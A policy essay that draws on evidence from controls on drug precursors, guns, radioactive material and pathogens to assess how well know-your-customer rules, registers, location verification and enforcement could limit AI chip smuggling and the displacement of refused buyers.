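Nobody measured how much computing power buyers got elsewhere after being refused a supercomputer. Researchers have better data on some other goods that sellers may supply only to identified or approved buyers. For guns and the chemicals used to make drugs, they can compare places or months with and without a rule. They can also measure what the rule was meant to reduce, such as drug use or killings, as well as the controlled sales.

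### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

Makers of methamphetamine, a strong stimulant, long depended on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in ordinary cold medicines. Regulators call chemicals used to make a drug precursors. These two take a complex, large-scale industrial process to produce, so a government has few manufacturers to watch, as it does with AI chips.

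In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers who were diverting precursors to illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50% and admissions for drug treatment by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%.

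Hospital admissions in California for three comparison drugs, heroin, cocaine and marijuana, did not change, according to *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a review of research on such controls by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray. A general change in how hospitals worked would probably have affected admissions for these drugs too. The figures also give no sign that users switched to them.

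The price returned to its old level within four months, and the other measures were near theirs within 18 months. Suppose hospital admissions recovered at a steady pace over that time. The action then prevented about as many as would normally occur in four and a half months:

50% × 18 months ÷ 2 = 4.5 months

That is a large benefit from one enforcement action, even though it didn't last. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, so a control can sharply reduce use without much reducing some of the harms linked to it.

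A sudden cut in supply would affect AI developers differently from drug laboratories. A laboratory uses up its precursors and soon needs more, while a chip works for years. A four-month interruption would barely affect a developer that already had its chips, though it could badly delay one that was about to buy them.

### Pharmacy limits and buyer records

Federal laws passed between 1988 and 2000 to control drug precursors each left some products unregulated, so drug producers kept switching to those. By 2004 many American laboratories were using cold medicine from ordinary shops. Over the next two years, 35 states limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most of these states also required customers to show identification, and 24 required shops to record each buyer in a logbook. In 2006 a federal law imposed similar rules nationwide.

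The states acted at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare changes in each state after its law took effect with changes in states that didn't yet have one. Police discovered 36% fewer laboratories. Small laboratories closed in greater numbers than large ones, so production capacity fell by less, about 26%. The true reductions may be somewhat bigger, because some police forces used the logbooks to find laboratories they would otherwise have missed.

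Methamphetamine users seem to have been barely affected. The estimated change in price was less than $3 a gram, compared with an average price of $49, and purity didn't fall. Positive drug tests at workplaces and in hospitals did not change significantly, nor did arrests for possessing or selling drugs of this kind.

Dobkin and colleagues think methamphetamine from elsewhere, mainly Mexico, filled the gap. They cite one estimate that large laboratories, mostly in Mexico, supplied 65% of the American market just before the state laws and 80% afterwards.

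Their results don't prove that every lost gram was replaced, however. The US Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that the smaller domestic laboratories supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004. If these laboratories lost 26% of their capacity and nobody made up for it, total supply would have fallen by:

26% × 35% ≈ 9%

The workplace tests can only rule out changes in use larger than about 10%, so they could have missed a fall of this size. They also count users rather than the amount each one takes, and somebody who halved their dose would still test positive for nearly as long.

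Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, estimated the replacement more directly, with a model based on laboratory seizures and prices. In their model, the controls raised domestic producers' costs by 114% to 190%, but Mexican supply cancelled 62% to 83% of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused. That percentage is roughly comparable to a displacement rate, but measures prices instead of quantities.

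The two studies disagree about whether users paid more. According to Giommoni and colleagues' summary, Freylejer and Orr's model implies price rises of 30% to 55%, depending on distance from the Mexican border. Dobkin and colleagues found almost no rise in the prices undercover police paid. Those police records are patchy, but a 30% rise should have been visible in them.

Some domestic producers also got around the purchase limits. Laboratory incidents fell steeply in the mid-2000s but then began to rise again, partly because groups of people each bought a small legal amount and pooled it, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013). A shop that relies on a paper logbook can't see what a customer has already bought elsewhere, and cloud providers that don't share records have the same problem.

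Western Australia required all pharmacies to use an electronic record of pseudoephedrine sales from November 2010. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* shows that refused sales had been rising until then, levelled off for six to eight months, and then fell. The plateau may mean that some customers had been going to pharmacies that had not been using the record, which now began to refuse them too. The later fall is harder to interpret, because pharmacy records don't show whether a customer gave up or found another source.

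Stricter approval at the pharmacy didn't solve the problem of imports. In 2010, Mississippi began requiring a doctor's prescription for these medicines. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found fewer small laboratories afterwards but no effect on the price of methamphetamine, and concluded that production may move out of state.

Governments may be tempted to count laboratories because police can find them, but that count misses drugs made abroad. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by counting the unregistered clusters it had closed at home while their owners rented chips abroad. The regulator's problem would be harder in one respect, because a developer who trains a model abroad can bring it home over the internet, whereas traffickers have to carry methamphetamine across a border.

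Methamphetamine production leaves toxic waste, and Dobkin and colleagues still count the laboratory closures as a success for that reason alone. Closing an unregistered cluster has no such benefit if the same training run takes place elsewhere.

### Where crime guns come from

When an American buys a gun from a licensed dealer, the dealer has to request a background check from the FBI, which usually takes minutes. If the FBI hasn't finished within three business days, the sale can go ahead, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Under Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud providers, by contrast, customers lose access if their check is incomplete when they reach the threshold.

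Federal law doesn't require a check when a private owner sells a gun. Some states go further. They may license every buyer, keep a register of who owns which gun, or both.

*Relationship Between Licensing, Registration, and Other Gun Sales Laws* (Webster, Vernick and Hepburn, 2001) examined whether gun sales laws such as licensing and registration make it harder for criminals to get guns locally. It used police traces of guns recovered in crimes in 25 cities to calculate what share had first been sold by a dealer in the same state.

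| State rules | Cities | Average share of crime guns first sold in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and registration | 5 | 33.7% |
| One of the two | 7 | 72.7% |
| Neither | 13 | 84.2% |

The difference is large, and Webster and colleagues could explain little of it by other features of the cities. But a share doesn't show how many guns criminals had. Take a city with 100 crime guns, 84 from inside the state and 16 from outside. Licensing and registration could bring the local share down to 34% in two very different ways:

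| | Local guns | Guns from other states | Total | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rules | 84 | 16 | 100 | – |
| After, if nobody finds another source | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0% |
| After, if everybody does | 34 | 66 | 100 | 100% |

The study therefore shows that the rules changed where criminals' guns came from, but not whether criminals had fewer of them. A survey of the chips in unregistered data centres would have the same problem. If most of the chips came from abroad, foreign supply could have replaced domestic supply, or the domestic rule could have worked and left only a little foreign supply.

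*Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* reports that, between 2010 and 2017, states with more gun laws were the source of crime guns in fewer other states and received crime guns from more. A state's gun laws can also benefit other states. After Virginia limited buyers to one handgun a month in 1993, police in the north-eastern United States traced fewer of their crime guns to Virginia relative to other southern states.

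Criminals also have local substitutes. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* documents a rise in privately made guns, which never pass through a dealer. They are especially common among crime guns in San Francisco, where it is hard to buy a gun legally. Only 6% to 8% of California's recovered crime guns had been reported stolen, and theft may be becoming less important as a source as privately made guns become easier to get.

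### Gun permits and homicide

Deaths are a better test of whether these rules work because they include killings with guns from any source. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Some states require a background check for every sale, including private ones, while others require buyers to get a permit first. Siegel measured how homicide changed after a state adopted either kind of law, compared with other states over the same period.

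| Law | Gun homicide | Other homicide | All homicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at every sale, no permit | +3.7% (−5.3% to +13.6%) | +2.9% (−2.6% to +8.8%) | +1.3% (−6.9% to +10.4%) |
| Permit for every gun | −18.3% (−32.0% to −1.9%) | −4.5% (−14.4% to +6.6%) | −15.4% (−28.5% to −0.01%) |

Figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Permit laws were associated with fewer gun homicides, and there was no sign that killers had switched to knives or other weapons. If all of them had switched, total homicides would not have fallen.

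Siegel cites two earlier studies that compared permit laws with point-of-sale checks and had similar results. In one, gun homicide in urban counties was 11% lower with permit laws and 10% higher with point-of-sale checks alone. The other linked permit laws to lower gun homicide in Connecticut and Missouri, but found no link for point-of-sale checks in Maryland and Pennsylvania.

These results probably overstate how certain the effect is. Only seven states had permit laws for all guns, and the interval for gun homicide runs from a third fewer deaths to almost no change. Each of these states had between 39 and 79 gun laws in 2022, and Siegel's model accounts for only three besides the permit law. In about half of the seven states, gun homicide was already changing at a somewhat different rate from the rest of the country before the permit law took effect.

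Still, the studies of deaths and of gun sources are consistent with each other. Criminals in states with strict rules get more of their guns from other states, yet fewer people seem to die, probably because traffickers replace only some of the guns that the rules keep from local buyers. A large shift in the source of a good therefore doesn't prove that the rule has failed.

Siegel suggests two reasons why permits might do more than checks at the point of sale. An applicant usually has to appear in person at a law enforcement agency, and the agency searches state records that a quick federal check can miss. A seller's check may take only minutes. Most proposals for know-your-customer checks on compute rely on the seller or cloud provider, so they are more like the weaker of the two gun laws. However, a cloud provider can spend far more time and money on each large customer than a gun shop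 can.

Guns, like AI chips, last for years and change hands easily. The main difference is that one gun is enough to kill somebody, so even a small leak matters, while a few leaked chips may be enough to run a large model but are useless for training one. Some killings also happen on impulse, unlike large training runs, and the effort of applying for a permit may prevent them.

### Radioactive material and invented companies

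Hospitals and industrial firms use small sealed sources of radioactive material. Some could be dangerous if misused, so American buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its licensing role. This system is closer to an approved list of AI developers than the rules for cold medicine or guns are, because an official must approve an organisation and its purpose before anyone may supply it with the material.

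GAO has tested this system with investigators who posed as buyers. In 2007 the NRC gave a licence to a company that existed only on paper, and suppliers then agreed to sell it more than the licence allowed. GAO also applied to Maryland for a licence under another invented name, but withdrew the application when state officials said they would visit the company. The NRC responded to the test by introducing visits and meetings for applicants it didn't know.

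By 2016 the checks had improved, but not enough. Regulators refused licences to two of the three fake companies GAO set up but licensed the third, and suppliers agreed to sell it enough radioactive material in total that stricter controls should have applied.

In 2022 investigators used fake licences to buy radioactive material from two suppliers, then arranged its safe return. GAO recommended that sellers confirm licences for such material with the regulator and that the NRC make the licences harder to fake, and the NRC agreed.

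In 2007 the weak point was the regulator, which failed to check the buyer, but by 2022 it was the sellers, who failed to check the licence. A register of AI developers could avoid the second failure fairly easily if sellers looked up each customer in the authority's own records instead of relying on a document from the customer.

A handful of tests can't show how often such a deception would succeed, and GAO had no group of refused buyers to follow, so the tests don't measure displacement. They do show that a regulator can look for weaknesses before an offender finds them. Invented buyers would be harder to use against chip suppliers, because an order for thousands of chips would attract much more scrutiny than one for a single piece of industrial equipment. But the dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest that a well-funded buyer can deceive a visiting inspector too.

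### The Global Shell Games experiment

An identity check on a company achieves little if anyone can set up a company without revealing who owns it. Political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy this is in an experiment called Global Shell Games. They posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. These firms set up companies for clients, and international standards required them to establish who those clients were.

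Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The researchers varied the emails at random to test what influenced the replies. Mentioning the international rules didn't make firms more careful.

These figures concern replies to a first email, and some firms might have asked for documents later. Even so, a persistent customer needs only one careless firm. If 22% of replies ask for nothing, the chance that ten replies in a row all ask for documents is:

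0.78^10 ≈ 8%

Thousands of firms will set up a company, but few can supply 20,000 chips, so a customer who approached ten of those suppliers would soon have no others to try. The experiment is more relevant to the documents that a chip buyer presents, because a cloud provider that checks a customer against a company register may learn only the name of a company whose real owner nobody has verified.

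### Why some reductions lasted

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 precursor controls and rated 14 of the controls effective. These included both actions against companies that diverted chemicals and five of the ten controls on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 on retail sales. Even that count overstates the success of the retail rules, since several were rated effective only because police found fewer laboratories.

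The effective controls worked for very different lengths of time. Those aimed at methamphetamine usually worked for four months to two years. The effects of a 1989 US law on heroin lasted two to five years. After a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine, the number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32% and had barely recovered eight years later.

Giommoni and colleagues think substitutes explain much of this difference. Methamphetamine producers can change chemicals and move their laboratories, while heroin and cocaine producers have fewer alternatives. The fall in cocaine is surprisingly large for a rule on a single chemical, so something else may have contributed. The review suggests checking whether other countries that import South American cocaine saw a similar fall at the same time, as they should have if the rule caused it.

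Methamphetamine became cheaper and purer in the years after the federal pharmacy rules were introduced, as a substitute production method matured. By 2010 most of the American supply came from this method, which relied on a different chemical and which Mexican manufacturers used on a large scale, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* reports that between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram in the United States fell from $152 to $66, and average purity rose from 56% to 92%.

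*Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* concludes that the benefits of the controls probably outweighed the burdens at first. Producers then adapted, but people with colds still had to show identification to buy medicine. The same could happen with compute if better training methods made a registration threshold ineffective against the developers it targeted while everyone else still had to register.

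Even when a product has no substitute, controls on it can fail if buyers can get it from a nearby place that doesn't restrict it. When the Czech Republic restricted cold medicines, drug producers got them from neighbouring countries with looser rules, and arrests and poisonings didn't fall. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, describes a similar shift worldwide. Between 2014 and 2024, methamphetamine seizures tripled, while the quantity of precursors intercepted fell by 85% and the number of laboratories dismantled fell by 94%. Changes in reporting explain some of the fall, but producers also moved to larger sites and to countries with weaker controls.

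Compute has some of the features that made controls last and some that made them fail:

| Condition | Evidence from other goods | Position of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Few substitutes | Longer effects for heroin and cocaine than for methamphetamine | Good for large training runs, poor for running a downloaded model |
| No nearby source without the rule | Mexican methamphetamine and out-of-state guns filled gaps | Poor if foreign data centres are open to refused customers |
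| Thorough check before purchase | Gun permits went with fewer deaths, and quick checks by sellers did not | Depends on who checks and how long they take |
| Records that follow the good | Private gun sales often escape any check | Good for rented chips, poor for chips that owners resell |

Methamphetamine is the most worrying precedent for regulating large developers, because its producers were organised, could get supplies from abroad and had the money to adapt, much like the Chinese companies that rented chips in South-East Asia. But chips are harder to replace than precursors. Mexican manufacturers needed only a few years to build an industry around a different chemical, while China has spent much longer trying to match the best American chips. A rule that covered foreign rentals as well as sales might therefore remain effective for longer than the limits on pharmacy sales did.

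## Design choices that change how much use is displaced

A government can decide how many developers to refuse, what to offer them instead, how closely to check approved buyers, and how much to spend on catching people who break the rules, though it can't change how badly a refused developer wants compute.

### How many developers to approve

A short list of approved developers is easier to check. Suppose 1,000 developers want compute above the threshold, each at one site, and inspectors can make 200 visits a year. Inspectors could visit each approved developer twice a year if the government approved 100, but only about once every four and a half years if it approved 910.

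But a short list also excludes more legitimate developers, whose purchases keep unregistered sellers in business. A smuggler has to pay for front companies, brokers and false papers before selling anything. In the price model above, the maximum prices refused users would pay for a unit of compute are spread evenly between 1 and 3. Suppose an unregistered seller pays 1.5 for each unit, plus 100 to set up the business.

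If the government refuses 900 developers, 600 of them buy from this seller at a price of about 1.67, which covers the units and each customer's 0.17 share of the set-up cost. If the government refuses only 90, the seller would have to charge 2.61 even if all of them bought. Most wouldn't pay that much, and each one who drops out raises the others' share of the set-up cost, so the business fails. The displacement rate falls from 67% to zero without extra policing. A longer list therefore weakens the premise that another channel has enough compute for refused users.

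These costs are invented, and a real seller may not depend on local customers. An American start-up could buy from smugglers who already serve China, and one very large refused developer might be enough to keep a seller in business.

The main objection to a long list is that it gives excluded parties more companies to hide behind. If one approved developer in 100 is a front company, a list of 100 contains one front and a list of 910 contains about nine. Even one front can do a lot of damage. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a single buyer took about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Inspectors could reduce this risk by visiting the largest buyers most often.

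Small firms, universities and foreign companies are the developers most likely to be left off a short list. A small firm may have nobody to handle the paperwork, a university lets many people use the same machines, and a foreign company's owners are harder to verify. A threshold of 10^26 operations would affect few of them, since renting the compute for such a run cost at least $100 million in 2024. Many would have to apply under the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues propose.

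A short list could also entrench the large developers on it, who would face fewer competitors and have a reason to lobby for strict entry conditions. Chip sellers would probably lobby for a longer list, because they want more customers. They already spend heavily on similar lobbying. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that, at a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill to give American companies first claim on AI chips. Most small firms can't afford to develop a leading model anyway, so a list with a high threshold would mainly hurt well-funded newcomers.

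### What registration costs approved users

In the United States, laboratories must register before they can work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the government vets the staff who handle them. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that the scheme covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people by the end of 2012. A list of several hundred organisations is therefore workable.

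Two laws tightened the scheme in 2001 and 2002. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. The table gives the results as reported in Discover's *Study*.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Increase in cost per paper |
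|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |

The figures for a comparison group did not change. All the scientists who spoke to the researchers complained about paperwork, because the rules require detailed records of how a laboratory transports, guards and uses the germs. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* adds that the laws restricted international collaboration.

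Registration may explain only part of the increase. Total papers rose after the laws, so funding must have grown much faster than output. If anthrax papers did not decline, anthrax funding rose at least 5.7-fold. New money takes years to produce papers, and some of it pays for buildings and equipment. The comparison group can rule out a general rise in the cost of research, but it can't rule out the effect of this delay and capital spending unless its own funding grew as quickly.

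A compute register should cost its users less, because cloud providers already keep most of the necessary records for billing. But any fixed cost is a larger share of a small user's budget. If approval cost a developer $500,000 in legal and audit fees, that would add 0.5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 50% to the cost of a $1 million project. Some small developers would then look for an unregistered supplier even though they could have got approval.

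### A legal route for excluded buyers

A government can also offer excluded buyers a legal alternative, such as an older chip. This weakens the premise that they will pay more to get compute elsewhere. Suppose a company values a smuggled B200 at 3 and can buy it for 2.4, a gain of 0.6. If it can legally buy an H200 that is worth 2 to it for 1.2, it gains 0.8, so it would choose the H200 if it were buying only one chip. A company with enough money and work for both may still buy both.

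The United States opened such a route to China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped refusing licences by default for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X, but not the B200. BIS now considers each application individually, and the exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that went to customers for use in the United States.
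- The exports must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- The buyer must have no prohibited military use for the chips and must screen anyone who will use them remotely.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips in the United States before they leave for China.

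The chips come from Taiwan, so on their way to China they have to pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. The more lenient policy does not apply to Chinese companies' offices in other countries.

The conditions on remote users will be hard to enforce because compliance depends on what happens in Chinese data centres. China allowed American officials only limited checks on supercomputers in the 1990s, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies mainly on what the exporter and the buyer report.

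The United States approved 10 Chinese buyers for Nvidia's AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H100 and H200 generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. The company didn't disclose how much of this came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At a price of $25,000 per chip, the sales would amount to 96,000 chips. Nvidia stopped these shipments in November without giving a reason, and has no current plans to resume them.

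The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which would be worth $15 billion at the same price. In August, Nvidia put its revenue from Chinese data centres at close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia may not have counted most of these chips as sold, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high.

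There seems to be no published estimate of smuggling since the January rule, so it is unclear whether smuggling fell. The price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October. CNA also reports an asking price of more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. H200 prices should have fallen if legal sales had met much of the demand, although the memory shortage may have offset some of the fall. Several large Chinese internet companies received only about 10,000 H200s each because Beijing held up the rest. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether legal sales reduce smuggling.

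The strongest argument against the H200 route is that it supplies the buyers the controls are meant to restrict. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. If all 600,000 H200s entered China and smuggling stopped completely, China would still receive 120,000 more H100-equivalents than smugglers brought in during 2025.

Renting chips would give the supplier more control than selling them, because the supplier can end a rental at any time. Egan and Heim make this case in a CNAS article, arguing that America should rent AI chips to China and not sell them. The equivalent for a domestic list would be a monitored cloud for universities and small firms that lack approval for larger amounts of computing power. This would probably work better than the H200 rule, because no foreign government could block it.

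### Registers and inspections

Checks after approval make it harder for an approved buyer to pass chips on. They make it less likely that another channel will have enough compute for displaced use, and more likely that the authorities will detect enough of the evasion to matter.

A chip register records who has each chip and is updated when the chip changes hands. As a step towards this, CNAS proposes requiring notification to BIS whenever someone exports a controlled chip, sends it on to another country or transfers its ownership. An inspector could then ask a company to show the chips it is supposed to have.

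The pathogen scheme shows how a register can miss the most important holders. In 1995 a man in Ohio used a fake letterhead to order plague bacteria from a supplier, which approved him as a laboratory and posted three vials. Congress then ordered new controls, which from April 1997 required laboratories to register if they sent or received dangerous germs, but not if they only kept germs they already had. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that had anthrax, and according to Morse the list was probably incomplete. The following year Congress extended registration to laboratories that possessed dangerous germs.

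A chip register that covered only new sales would have the same gap, since the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But the gap would shrink fairly quickly. If the world's stock keeps doubling every seven months, chips that existed when the register began would make up at most a quarter of the stock after 14 months.

A register is only as accurate as the reports people send in, so someone has to inspect the chips. Owners can fool inspectors with dummy servers, as the Supermicro case suggests, or move the real chips the day after an inspection. More frequent visits would help, but they would interrupt the owner's staff more often and require many more inspectors.

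Neither method shows what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, but it would still produce many false alarms where training is rare. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well it detects training that customers disguise.

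A meter on the chip itself could count operations wherever the chip went. Al Ramiah and colleagues hope to have a first version of their usage limit within a year, but Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. By that estimate, the total is at least five and a half years. If training became three times as efficient every year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would by then take about 2.4 × 10^23, so a limit set today would be far too high to control it.

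### Location verification

Software can check a chip's location much more often than an inspector can. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method, which measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message.
2. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity.
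3. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server:

10 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer, because it needs time to compute its reply and cables rarely run in a straight line. A dishonest owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by using a faster connection, such as a radio link. Radio signals travel at nearly the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a careful regulator would use the larger distance that this speed gives.

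| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, through fibre | Farthest the chip can be, at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

A server in Kuala Lumpur is nearly 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan on either assumption, while a reply after 20 milliseconds does not. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, even if the signal travelled through fibre. That leaves the chip very little time to compute its answer.

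The result shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia would have passed the test every time while a company in Shanghai used them. The test also doesn't detect whether an approved developer is training a forbidden model. It works only if each chip's secret key stays inside the chip, because anyone who copied the key to a machine in Malaysia could use that machine to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

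The regulator also needs a rule for chips that stop responding, such as an inspection after a certain number of missed replies. Such a chip may have been smuggled to Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a faulty network connection. Without a rule, a smuggler can avoid detection by leaving the chip disconnected from the internet.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for American AI chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to tell the government if they had credible information that chips had been diverted. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

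The version of the bill that Eastland describes would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or a way of monitoring a buyer's inventory. The bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence act in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland cites unnamed people who said that the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed accepted it for the final text on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence act, as it has done every year for half a century, before the bill could become law.

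An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. The claim that it is impossible has become hard to defend. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100s, and on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are. The claim that tracking is untested is stronger, because a demonstration with cooperative owners doesn't show how well the method would work on millions of chips, some of whose owners want to defeat it. Manufacturers may also face new compliance costs.

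Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It could help with cases like Megaspeed's, in which investigators have spent two years trying to find out where the chips went. It would be less useful against a buyer that isn't a cloud company, or one that resells its chips and disappears.

### Enforcement capacity

Better enforcement makes detection more likely and raises smugglers' prices. More detection weakens the premise that the authorities detect too little, and higher prices weaken the premise that refused users will pay more, for those who can't afford them.

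BIS has little money for enforcement. In June 2025, CNAS put the bureau's annual budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcing export controls. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute smuggled into China in 2025 would be worth about $12 billion, more than 200 times the enforcement budget. The White House had asked Congress to give BIS $313 million for 2026, and CNAS argued that the increase would probably pay for itself in fines.

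Fines could be large enough to deter smugglers if the authorities imposed them more often. CNAS thinks that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. In one of the orders described earlier, the buyer paid $103 million for hardware with a list value of about $50 million, which leaves the seller up to $53 million. A fine of $200 million would cancel that gain on average if the seller had to pay it in about one case in four:

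53 ÷ 200 ≈ 26%

That is close to the share of smuggled compute that Epoch AI thinks journalists and investigators have noticed, but CNAS says that smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to any penalty. Many smugglers also live outside the reach of American courts, and a shell company can disappear before anyone collects the fine. Raising the maximum fine would therefore probably achieve less than catching more of the people who can be made to pay.

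Rewards for informants are a cheap way to catch more violators, because employees and business partners know things that inspectors would not find. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A $200 million fine would bring a reward of $20 million to $60 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. The Senate has passed the bill, but the House must also approve it. The reward would be worth little if the fine went unpaid, and BIS would need enough staff to handle the reports.

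### Resellers and other countries

A government can also make sellers do more of the checking. CNAS wants chip companies to investigate their customers more thoroughly and require their distributors to do the same, so that the duty applies at each sale. The US rule of November 2026 does some of this. According to the National Law Review, a supplier that sells without a licence must warn the recipient that it will need one if it later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies. Companies that finance data centres may also be affected, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A bank that has lent money for a data centre has a strong interest in knowing whether the tenants could cause the operator to lose its chip supply.

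Checks by resellers cost the government little, but resellers profit from the sales they are supposed to prevent. GAO found the same conflict of interest among computer exporters in the 1990s. A duty on resellers works best when BIS can compare their reports with other records, such as a chip register.

Even perfect enforcement at home won't stop developers who are refused compute from turning to suppliers in countries without the rule. Agreement among supplier countries makes it less likely that these developers can find enough compute elsewhere. Such agreement worked fairly well for supercomputers, since refused buyers mostly couldn't get a comparable machine from another country.

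For AI chips, the most important foreign suppliers may be those that sell chipmaking machines. The Match Act, another bill that lawmakers agreed to include in the defence act, would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over sales of these machines to China. If that failed, the United States would apply its own controls to foreign companies. This could keep Chinese chips scarce and inferior for longer, making it less likely that compute from another channel would serve the same purpose. The main objection will come from the allies, whose companies would lose business. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

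A refused American developer's easiest alternative is a foreign cloud, so a domestic approved list would need other countries' cooperation on rented compute more than on machines. The United States could follow the method of the November rule and require a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that rents large amounts of compute to developers who aren't on the list. That would extend the list to most of the world's advanced AI chips without a treaty. It would work only while the operators of foreign data centres want American chips more than they want the refused customers.
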